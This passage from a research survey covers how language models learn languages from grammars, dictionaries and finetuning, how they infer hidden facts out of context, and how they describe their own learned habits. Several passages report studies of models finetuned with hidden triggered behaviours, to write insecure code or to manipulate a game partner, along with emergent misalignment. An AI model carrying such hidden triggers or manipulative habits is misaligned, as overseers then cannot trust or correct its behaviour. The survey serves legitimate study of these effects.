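GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had the same accuracy as each other on each of the four smallest grammars when they translated from a language with agreement into one without it. That task requires little more than dropping an ending. Two models of different ability rarely make the same number of mistakes on four tests, so some sentences may have had more than one defensible translation, or the scoring may have rejected good answers.

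The alphabet also affected accuracy. With the largest grammars, GPT-5 got 20.8% of sentences right when the second language used Latin letters, 15.8% with Hebrew letters and 15.0% with Cyrillic. When the researchers added Hebrew vowel marks, every model scored zero with every grammar, including the 46-rule grammar on which GPT-5 had scored 99.6% in plain Hebrew. Petty and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to produce character sequences that resemble their training data. The way computers store text may also contribute. Several marks on one letter can be stored in different orders, so two words that look the same can fail an exact comparison unless the researchers standardise the order first.

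### What the formal tests add to the Kalamang results

The overlap scores in the table are much higher than the share of correct sentences, and the gap widens as the task gets harder. GPT-5-mini scored 44.3 chrF++ with the largest grammar but got only about one sentence in 77 right. The 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 76.5 with the smallest grammar but got no sentences right, mainly because it put words in the wrong order or chose some of them wrongly. A model could therefore score in the fifties on Kalamang with very few fully correct translations. Overlap scores are a poor measure of grammatical accuracy, though exact matching would be too harsh for a real language, where a sentence usually has several good translations.

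Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against Aycock and colleagues, who found that models rely on a grammar book's examples and gain little from its explanations. The results do refute the strongest version of that claim. GPT-5 had no examples and could not have guessed from a word list that the object comes first, so it must have used the structural rules.

A formal grammar is much easier to use than a book, however. It is complete and unambiguous, and it gives each word exactly one counterpart. The test grammars don't even include prepositional phrases such as "on the beach". Petty and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on one part of the task, applying clean rules. Together with the Kalamang findings, their results suggest that strong models can apply an explicit rule, and that much of the difficulty with a grammar book is finding the relevant passage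 and turning it into such a rule. A study by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It paired individual grammar rules with relevant sentences and found that retrieving the right rule was a bottleneck, although models also struggled to apply complex rules.

### Rules in ordinary prose, without examples

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models on rules written in ordinary English, again with no example of a correct answer. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine patterns from their training text. They designed the rules so that correct results would look unlike normal text, and ran each task 50 times on each of five older systems, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3.

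The researchers first had to rule out simple copying from the prompt. They gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for an ordinary English story. In the median answer, 0.2% of the letter pairs came from the list. When they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share rose to 57%. GPT-4o had responded to the description of the pairs as well as to their presence in the prompt.

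In a harder task, models had to translate between two invented systems under about 15 rules. The ending *-qw*, for instance, marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second. All five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. A model could do this by copying endings from the prompt, so Zimmerman and colleagues made a version in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The word "two" in the prompt, for example, had to become the digit 2. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 scored a median of 0.65 when it reasoned in writing. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two openly available models, OLMo and Llama, scored 0.

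Qwen3 with written reasoning occasionally matched the answer key exactly, which is good evidence that a model can follow a complex set of prose rules without examples. But most answers contained errors, and the sharp fall in the second version resembles the effect of unfamiliar alphabets in Petty and colleagues' tests. Models seem to follow a rule less reliably when the correct output looks strange.

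### Borrowed and invented vocabulary

Prior knowledge of other languages also affects how much a model has to learn. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 21 artificial languages that people already use, including Esperanto, Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya. All have some presence on the web, so the test cannot guarantee that the models have never seen them. However, it can compare languages whose creators borrowed words from natural languages with those whose creators invented words from scratch.

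The first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows the difference. It begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" in Interlingua, which has a borrowed vocabulary, and "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf" in Kotava, which has an invented one. Someone who has studied neither language can guess from the Interlingua that the sentence concerns human beings, birth and freedom, but can't guess this from the Kotava.

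Jeong and colleagues asked ten open-weight models to translate sentences with no reference material. Translating into English, the models averaged 35.2 chrF++ on languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 on those with invented vocabulary. The score of 14.5 is close to what a model gets on Kalamang with no help. Translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. The models scored much lower on Volapük, which borrowed words but altered them heavily, than on similar languages, as one would expect if models depend on recognising the words.

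Jeong and colleagues estimated how much of each language a model had seen by searching the training text of one model, OLMo 2, for short sequences from their collection. Among languages with borrowed vocabulary, those that appeared more often tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the groups they highlight. They found no such relationship for languages with invented vocabulary, but with only five of those, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

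Adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped more with invented vocabulary, which the models knew less well, than with borrowed vocabulary. For each word in a sentence, Jeong and colleagues added the entry with the closest spelling. This improved the English translations of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabulary and 5.1 for borrowed vocabulary. For OLMo 2, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2 points. These gains are modest beside the gap of about 20 points between invented and borrowed vocabulary, perhaps because the entry with the closest spelling is often the wrong one.

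### How quickly finetuning teaches a language

Jeong and colleagues then finetuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on eight of the languages, each with more than 20,000 sentence pairs, and tested it at intervals. Scores for Esperanto and its relatives started high and rose gradually. For Quenya and Klingon, the two languages with invented vocabulary, scores stayed low for about the first 16,000 tokens and then climbed steeply. The table gives scores before training and after about a million tokens.

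| Language | Into the language, before | Into the language, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |

The flat start suggests that finetuning needs a lot of evidence when little of the vocabulary is familiar. The printed examples in the Kalamang grammar total only 18,300 tokens, yet Gemini 1.5 Flash scored above 30 with them in its prompt. The comparison is loose because Gemini is a different model and Jeong and colleagues count only the tokens of the translations their model had to produce. Still, a model can apparently learn more from a small set of sentences in its prompt than from one brief round of training on them.

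The contrast between the two kinds of vocabulary is based on only a few languages. Jeong and colleagues class the vocabularies of Lojban and Toki Pona as borrowed, yet the model started almost as low on these languages as on Quenya. How familiar the words were to the model may explain its starting scores better than whether they were borrowed. The final scores may also overstate how well the model learned the languages, because the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences. Some of those collections contain formulaic text, such as translations from the game Minecraft.

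One example shows that the model learned more than a list of word-for-word equivalents. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so speakers combine them to express anything complicated. Before training, the model translated "My hovercraft is full of eels" into an ungrammatical sentence that kept the English word "eels". After 262,144 tokens, it called the hovercraft a "water-moving house" and the eel a "rope fish", the same phrases as in the reference translation. The model may have seen one or both phrases in training, but it had learned to use them where English has a single word.

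### Rewarding good translations

Šnajdr and colleagues wanted to teach a model to use reference material for a language that is new to it, a more general skill than learning a single language, such as Klingon, through finetuning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 11 languages and varieties, including four forms of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. They then tested it on five others not included in this training, among them Kalamang.

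Every full prompt contained a sentence to translate, two dictionary entries for each of its words, a few similar sentences with translations and, where available, two passages from a grammar. It also included an instruction to reason step by step before translating. The researchers compared two ways of training on these prompts.

In supervised finetuning, the model learns to reproduce the reference translation token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, was the chrF of the final translation divided by 100, which gives a number between 0 and 1. An answer with no readable translation got zero. The program did not score the reasoning, so the model could reason in any way that improved its translations.

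The training method compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. If the rewards have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, an answer with reward *r* gets an advantage of (*r* − μ)/σ. Suppose four answers score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Training makes the last more likely and the first less likely, and hardly affects the middle two. The model can therefore learn from a difficult sentence even if all its translations are poor, as long as some are better than others.

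The table gives the results with full reference material, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Romansh scores are for translation into German, and the others are for translation from English.

| Model | Romansh varieties used in training | Kalamang | Average of Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1 | 25.6 | 16.5 |
| Supervised finetuning | 60.2 | 28.6 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 34.6 | 24.8 |

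Across all five new languages, reinforcement learning raised the average from 18 to 27, while supervised finetuning lowered it to 9. The average for a Llama model with 3 billion weights likewise rose from 14 to 24 with reinforcement learning and fell to 9 with supervised finetuning.

Šnajdr and colleagues attribute the difference to what each training method encourages. A supervised model trained to reproduce thousands of German translations can do well by memorising what Romansh words mean. When the researchers removed the reference material, the supervised model still scored 46 on the Romansh varieties from its training, while the reinforcement-learning model scored 30. The reinforcement-learning model had memorised less and relied more on its prompt, an approach that is useful with any language.

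This explanation is plausible, but reinforcement learning also let the model write out its reasoning, whereas supervised finetuning trained it on bare translations and presumably taught it to skip the reasoning. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the chain of thought. A lack of skill is also unlikely to fully explain the supervised model's failure. On Kachin, a language of Myanmar and its neighbours, it scored 1.3 with the reference material and 18.3 without it. A wrong translation in the right alphabet usually scores more than 1.3, so the model was probably producing answers in the wrong form or language.

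Another concern is that chrF was both the reward and the test. A model could learn to match more letters without conveying more of the meaning, and no human judged the translations. The printed examples are at least encouraging. For a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the supervised model wrote that Rustam wants to wash his hands, while the model trained with the chrF reward wrote, "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

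Practice with reference material seems to have produced most of the gain. A model trained by reinforcement learning without this material, and given it only in the test, scored 28 when translating into Kalamang, little better than the untrained model's 25.6. But the practice mostly improved the use of dictionaries and example sentences. The grammar passages added little to translations into Kalamang and even less, 0.2 points, to those into English.

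None of the extra training concerned the five test languages. Training on other subjects can therefore make a model better at drawing conclusions from the same evidence. A designer of a restricted system who tests a model before such training may underestimate what it can infer afterwards.

### Supplying the grammatical reasoning

If models fail to work out how a rule applies, researchers can try doing that step for them. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as *Reasoning over Grammar*, tried several kinds of help with Manchu, a historically prominent language related to Xibe, which people still speak in northwest China. One prompt gave the model a sentence already divided into its grammatical parts. Dictionary entries helped, but grammatical information did not. Asking the model to reason step by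 step made the translations worse, according to Pei and colleagues.

In later work, Pei and colleagues supplied much of the reasoning for the model. They used Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 speakers in Nepal. Linguists have built treebanks for both languages, which are collections of sentences annotated with each word's role and the word it depends on. A program turned each annotated sentence into a worked analysis that combined the smallest phrases step by step into the full sentence, inserting a grammar rule wherever one applied. The program left blanks for the meanings of words and phrases, and the model had to fill these in before translating the sentence into English.

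For comparison, the researchers gave models the same dictionary entries and relevant rules in a plain list. Qwen3-8B scored 20.8 chrF on Chintang with the list and 31.2 with the worked analysis. On Xibe, its score rose only from 26.7 to 27.8. The largest model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, rose from 31.6 to 36.5 on Chintang and from 35.9 to 37.4 on Xibe. The improvements were larger when another language model rated how much of the meaning each translation preserved. On that measure, the large Gemma model's Chintang translations went from 43 to 65 out of 100. The smallest Gemma model had mixed results, and its chrF score on Xibe fell from 22.2 to 17.5.

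The worked analysis states which words belong together, which a plain list of rules does not, so the two prompts differ in more than arrangement, although Pei and colleagues describe them as containing the same linguistic information. The gain therefore comes partly from expert knowledge about the particular sentence. To translate a new text, a model would need a person or a reliable program to supply the same kind of analysis. The experiment still shows that models can benefit from grammar when the prompt specifies where each rule applies, which helps explain why they gain so little from a book that leaves them to work this out.

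The researchers next tried to teach models to produce the analyses. They filled in the blanks and finetuned four of the smaller models on the completed analyses. Qwen3-8B's score on Chintang rose from 20.8 to 25.1, but finetuning on translations alone raised it to 23.6. On Xibe, finetuning with the analyses lowered its score from 26.7 to 25.8. The models quickly learned the format but often misidentified how words were related or chose the wrong meaning for a word with several senses.

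Further reinforcement learning barely changed the scores. Qwen3-8B went from 25.1 to 25.5 on Chintang and from 25.8 to 26.2 on Xibe, and other models gained or lost similarly small amounts. Three-quarters of the reward depended on the final translation, and the rest on the format and the meanings of intermediate phrases. No part of the reward directly measured whether the model had analysed the sentence correctly.

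Differences between the two experiments may explain why Šnajdr and colleagues obtained gains while Pei and colleagues did not. Šnajdr and colleagues' model could use any reasoning that improved its translation, and it had similar translated sentences to work from. Pei and colleagues' models had already learned to follow a fixed format, had no such sentences in their prompts, and had to produce a full grammatical analysis of a language they had barely learned. They also generated only four or eight answers for each prompt. If none of those contained a correct analysis, the reward could not reinforce one.

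## Finetuning experiments with a hidden fact spread over many examples

In the translation tests, a model could usually find its evidence in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots*, the study that defined inductive out-of-context reasoning, instead finetuned models on thousands of short examples that each revealed very little about a hidden value *z*. It then asked the models about *z* without the examples in the prompt and without letting them reason in writing. The study mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, but other researchers have continued to use its tasks.

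### Naming a city from its distances

In the Locations task, *z* is the position of a city. The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a code name, such as City 50337 for Paris. Every training example is a question and answer about the distance or compass direction between a code-named city and another place. In one example, the question is how far City 50337 is from Santiago, and the answer is 11,800 kilometres.

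If an example put City 50337 only 20 kilometres from Versailles, a model could guess Paris from that alone. To prevent this, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorised in pretraining.

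The finetuning examples compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, using two kinds of question and five phrasings of each, for 5,000 examples per city. Another 45 per city compared the hidden cities with each other and with themselves, bringing the total to 5,045 per city and 25,225 for all five. The researchers finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own code names and known cities, and each copy went through its examples once.

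The models learned the training task fairly well. For distant cities that were not in their training examples, their answers were off by 283 kilometres on average, less than the distance from Paris to London. They did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometres, probably because the training examples included no distances that short.

The researchers then asked which city each code stood for, and the models named the right one 56% of the time. The models could also pick out the city's country and a common local food from lists of five. In one version of the food question, where the four wrong answers came from nearby countries, the models gave the right food a probability of 57%, against 20% for a random guess. The food question is a two-hop question with the country as the bridge entity, and models often get such questions wrong.

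A model could score well just by outputting "Paris" for any mystery city. The researchers corrected for this with a shuffled-prompt baseline. They kept "Paris" as the target answer but asked about the other code names as well, and measured how often the model output "Paris" overall. A model that always outputs "Paris" scores 100% on City 50337, but its baseline is also 100%, so its score doesn't show that it has learned anything about that city. Only a model that outputs "Paris" more often for City 50337 than for the other codes has linked the two. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the score of a model without the finetuning.

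The models had some advantages that the baseline does not remove. When the hidden city was Ankara, finetuned models identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers chose famous cities. Every prompt also began with an instruction that described the model as the assistant of a GPS company whose codes stand for real cities, so the model only had to infer which city a code stood for.

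### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks depend less on knowledge of the world and more on arithmetic or statistics.

| Task | Hidden value | One training example | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | How often a named coin lands heads | The result of a single flip | Is this coin more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | The rule behind a random name, such as *x* + 14 | The function's output for one number | What is the function's definition? |
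| Mixture of Functions | Two rules with no names, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x* | Three numbers and their outputs under one of the rules | Which of these five rules were possible? |
| Parity Learning | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd | What is the value of this variable? |

Each Coins model learned about four coins: two fair, one that favoured heads and one that favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half. GPT-3.5 could identify the direction of a coin's bias better than chance but could not distinguish a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 could do both.

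Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did well when asked whether the bias was 70% or 80%. All the finetuned models preferred 80%, so a single model's answer did not reveal which bias it had trained on. However, the models trained on 80% preferred it more strongly. By comparing probabilities across models, the researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. The researchers do not know why.

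In Functions, GPT-3.5 learned 19 rules from 96,000 examples and could write a correct definition for most of the simple ones. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define *x* + 5, for which it often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. It had apparently learned that the function added a small number but could not specify which. It also did poorly on rules that combined multiplication and addition.

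Simple rules like these are common in ordinary text, so the models might have succeeded only because they had seen them so often. The researchers tested this with larger constants, and models could still define *x* + 883, which is presumably rare in pretraining data. The models could also run a function backwards, finding an input that would give a stated output, even though earlier research had found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The researchers suggest that the models already knew how to invert simple arithmetic.

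Combining two hidden functions was much harder. The models scored 6 percentage points above the baseline when applying one function to the output of another, and 20 points above it when adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions. Even these scores required training the models to combine eight of the other functions. This was the only part of the study in which the researchers trained the models on a type of question that they also used in the test.

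The hidden values in the other four tasks all belong to names. A name may give a model something to associate with what it learns, and it also shows that there is something to find. Mixture of Functions has no names. For each model, the researchers chose two rules out of five, and each training example used one of them without identifying it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When they had to pick both rules from a list, they did poorly, but still better than the baseline. Documents in a real training set are rarely labeled with what they have in common, so this is probably the most realistic of the five tasks.

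On Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a variable, compared with a baseline of 50% for guessing. Two versions of Llama 3 also beat the baseline, and the 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating the values than the 70-billion-parameter version.

However, a model could learn the variables in the parity task without combining evidence from different examples, because some examples reveal a variable's value by themselves. The same variable could appear more than once in a sum, and two copies cancel out. For example, A + B + B + C + C is odd exactly when A is 1. About 18% of the possible sums of five variables reduce to a single variable in this way. If sums of four, five and six variables were equally common, about 6% of all the examples, or roughly 1,900 of the 32,000, were of this kind.

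GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the hidden values in all four tasks the researchers gave it. They left out Functions because of the cost. On Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so it must have been better at using what it had learned. On Locations it was better at both, with an average error of about 180 kilometres. This looks like an effect of scale, but OpenAI does not publish how the two models or their finetuning methods differ.

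### Why finetuning beat the prompt

The researchers also put training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of finetuning on them. On average, this worked worse than finetuning in all five tasks, and it essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. The newer GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at naming cities from examples in its prompt, but not as good as the finetuned models.

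For languages, by contrast, prompting seemed to work better than finetuning. This is probably because the two tasks need different amounts of computation. When translating, a model can find a similar sentence in the prompt and adapt it. To infer "Paris" from a list of distances, it has to combine many lines, because no single line resembles the answer. Without written reasoning, it must do this in a single forward pass. Finetuning spreads this work over many weight updates. The Locations models processed their examples in batches of 32, so training updated their weights nearly 800 times before testing.

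*Connecting the Dots* argues that GPT-3.5 probably learned the city during finetuning, rather than memorising the distances and working out the city only when asked. GPT-3.5 could not work out the city when the prompt contained the distances, so it is unlikely to have done so by recalling them from memory.

This argument is reasonable, but the comparison behind it was uneven. The prompts held at most 200 examples because GPT-3.5's context window was small, whereas the finetuned models trained on 5,045 for each city and 32,000 for the parity task. The researchers also did not let the prompted model use a chain of thought, which could have let it count coin flips or test candidate cities one by one. They chose their tasks to show what finetuning could do, made no special effort to improve the prompts, and do not claim that finetuning is better in general. A current model could fit all 5,045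 examples about a city in its context window and reason about them at length, and would probably do far better than GPT-3.5.

### A retest on OLMo 3

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, repeated the function and city tasks on OLMo 3, an open model released with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during pretraining. They finetuned a series of these checkpoints on the same kind of data and asked each to identify the hidden function or city.

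Later checkpoints were not reliably better at identifying the hidden value. A checkpoint that could identify it might be followed by one that could not, and then by another that could. The researchers found the same instability in tests that needed no finetuning. In one, the prompt contains sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The largest OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were steady over the same period.

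Wen and colleagues hypothesise that shallow patterns and more general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevails. They ruled out some simpler explanations, for instance by showing that one more training step hardly changed the results. Larger models generalised more often than smaller ones but were unstable on harder tasks.

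A single failed test is weak evidence that a model can't make a particular inference, because a slightly earlier or later version might succeed. OLMo 3 is also much less capable than the leading commercial systems of late 2026, so its results don't show how well those systems would do.

### Models that describe their own habits

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues replaced the hidden city with a hidden habit of the model. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of Betley and Bao's experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba.

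In the first experiment, the training examples are choices between a safe option and a gamble, such as a small certain reward and a 50% chance of a large one. The right answer is always the gamble. In the second, the model learns to write computer code with security flaws. In the third, it plays a game called Make Me Say, where it must get another player to say a secret word without using the word. None of the training examples has the model describe what it does.

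Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to describe its habit. When they finetuned just one layer of each model, the answers were correct 100% of the time for gambling and 85% for insecure code. In the game, they were correct 66% of the time when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". Bozoukov and colleagues also applied the internal change produced by the gambling data in a test about code, and the reverse. Only 10% to 22% of the answers then described the habit being tested, so the questions do not lead just any altered model to report that habit.

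Some of the questions give better evidence than others that the model can describe its learned behavior. When asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", a model that has learned to choose the risky option may answer "risk" out of the same habit, without describing itself. Habit alone is less likely to explain a correct answer when researchers tell the model that finetuning has changed how it chooses between lotteries and ask in which direction. Naming the secret word is better evidence still, because the model has learned never to say it, although the word presumably appears in the other player's lines.

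The strongest evidence that models can infer a hidden fact about themselves comes from a study by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They finetuned GPT-4o and its smaller version to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of an option mattered. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from a stereotype about bold or careful people, and they had no writing style to imitate.

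Self-description works much less well when the habit is rare. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) finetuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, most of which misbehaved only under a narrow condition. One, for example, answered in French whenever a certain marker appeared before the question. When asked a general question about its behaviour, such a model tends to give stock phrases about being helpful and harmless. They then trained a small add-on that kept the habit active inside the model while it answered, and all seven models with a hidden habit reported it. Because the add-on was built from each model's own finetuning data, it is useful for inspecting models but doesn't show that they would have reported their habits without it.

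Models can be poor at predicting their own behaviour even without a narrow trigger. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine tests, including whether they would give in to pressure from a user. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

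These results are compatible with the finetuning experiments. Finetuning on a single habit changes a model in one strong and simple way, and the model can often describe that change. Its ordinary behaviour comes from long and varied training, and it seems to have no comparable summary of that behaviour.

### Recognising a chatbot from its replies

In the experiments so far, the model had to infer the hidden fact from many observations. The hidden fact can also be the missing link between a general description and an observation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested this with three invented chatbots. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, such as seeing a wet lawn and concluding that it rained.

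The chatbot Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross replies only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described each chatbot but included no samples of its replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies showed one of these behaviours, and asked the model its name.

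GPT-4o identified Pangolin. After one or more replies in German, it gave that name at least 84% of the time, and Axolotl, the next most common answer, less than 1% of the time. But it also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no replies, so the German text accounts for only part of the score. It did not identify Albatross or Axolotl, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of words that began with vowels. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

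In the Pangolin case, GPT-4o inferred a latent fact. The training data described Pangolin but did not identify the speaker in the test, and the conversation contained German but no name. The inference was very short, though. Finetuning may only have tied the word "Pangolin" to the idea of German so closely that one brought up the other.

A second experiment put the observations into the training data as well. Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. They compared a model that had first read the descriptions of the chatbots with one that had not. In the replies of the model that had read them, half of the words began with vowels after four rounds, while the other model needed all seven to reach that level. Knowing about Axolotl had apparently made its behaviour easier to learn.

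The researchers suggest that the model had worked out that it was supposed to be Axolotl. The timing does not fit this very well. The model's use of vowels rose sharply in the fourth round, but its use of the name Axolotl increased only until the second round and then declined, apart from a brief recovery in the fifth. The researchers consider it possible that the model was forgetting the name as training went on. Alternatively, the descriptions may have made the habit easier to pick up without the model concluding anything about its identity. GPT-4o mini learned no faster with the descriptions than without them.

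### Narrow training with broad effects

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the hidden fact deliberately, but finetuning can also teach a model something that nobody meant to include. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned models to give old names from the time of the naturalist John James Audubon when asked for a bird species. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 then took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model, and Qwen3-8B showed no significant change.

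This result lies somewhere between inferring a fact and copying a style. None of the examples gives a date, but together they suggest a latent fact, that the speaker lives in the 19th century. But old bird names mostly occur in old books, so training on them might just make the model imitate such books. The two explanations are hard to separate because a good imitation of a 19th-century writer also gets the facts of the period right. The persona is broad enough, though, to show that GPT-4.1 learned more than a list of names.

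A particular person's identity is easier to check than a persona of this kind. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could identify a person from facts in the prompt, so the test does not meet the strict definition of inductive out-of-context reasoning. They gave OLMo 3 between 90 and 102 biographical answers that fitted one historical figure, such as Adolf Hitler, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the fraudster Bernie Madoff. They then asked for the speaker's name. The largest model answered "Hitler" about 90% of the time from two trillion tokens of pretraining onwards. On further questions, such as the name of the speaker's doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

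Here the model clearly inferred a latent fact, since the name was not in the prompt. The evidence was less scattered than the number of answers suggests, though. The researchers call each fact generic, but one of them, that the speaker's dog is called Blondi, is enough to identify Hitler on its own.

Models finetuned to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes one hypothesis, that the model detects a malicious intent behind the code and adopts it more generally. If so, the model has inferred something about the code's author that no example states. But the effect is not reliable. When Wen and colleagues finetuned different checkpoints of OLMo 3 on the same insecure code, some became more likely to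 choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Terry tested for a milder version of the same effect. He finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. If the models inferred the kind of person who supports such teams, the Southern one should have become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

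Both finetuned models' political answers changed, but with no consistent lean to either side. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both finetuned models occasionally rated it at 1. The two gave similar answers on most questions. When Terry asked for explanations, the Southern model sometimes defended the low rating and sometimes replied that it should have been a 9. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or may have made them less coherent. Neither would be an inference about the teams' supporters, and the data contained no political style to copy. A change in a model's answers after narrow training therefore does not by itself show that the model has found a hidden fact.

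Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which of these outcomes a given set of examples will produce. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that they have repeatedly been surprised and still rely on rules of thumb. There may be some regularity, however. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a trained persona appears on the subject it was trained on and on other subjects, and finds that the relation between the two can change with the depth of the finetuned layers.

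Mixing in ordinary data does not necessarily help either. *Homeopathic Learning* used finetuning examples that gave old bird names in reply to prompts beginning with one person's name, and ordinary bird names in reply to prompts beginning with another's. It mainly found that diluting the unusual examples can strengthen their effect.

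## Combining two separately learned facts without written reasoning

Models can fail to combine two facts that their training data state outright, even though this looks much easier than the hidden-city task, where a model had to extract one fact from thousands of weak clues. Researchers finetuned models on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a town called Showing." Each pair was enough to answer a question such as where Russ's spouse was born, but the models failed completely when they had to answer without written reasoning. Meanwhile, released models were getting better at similar questions about the real world. This apparent conflict arises largely because the two groups of models had learned their facts in different ways.

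### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This was an early sign that finetuned facts are hard to use, even in questions that involve only one fact.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 invented names and descriptions for fictitious celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random so that no earlier training document could contain the pairings. For some celebrities, the training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for the others the description always came first. When the researchers prompted the finetuned model with the second half of a sentence, the correct first half was no more likely than a random one.

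Models may struggle to recall a name from its description because, when the name comes first in the training text, next-token prediction only trains them to produce the description from the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one version of the test, Meta's Llama scored 0%, while GLM, a Chinese model also trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text, scored about 80%. A finetuning method designed to counter the problem raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

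More data alone does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but keeping each name intact.

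To answer a two-hop question, the model must therefore have stored both facts in the direction the question follows. A model that has seen only "Hay is married to Russ" may be unable to recall Hay as Russ's spouse.

### Two invented facts

The example of Russ and Hay comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). They wanted a test that a model could pass only by combining facts, so they invented all the facts. Each of their 693 triplets consists of a person, that person's spouse (the bridge entity) and the town where the spouse was born.

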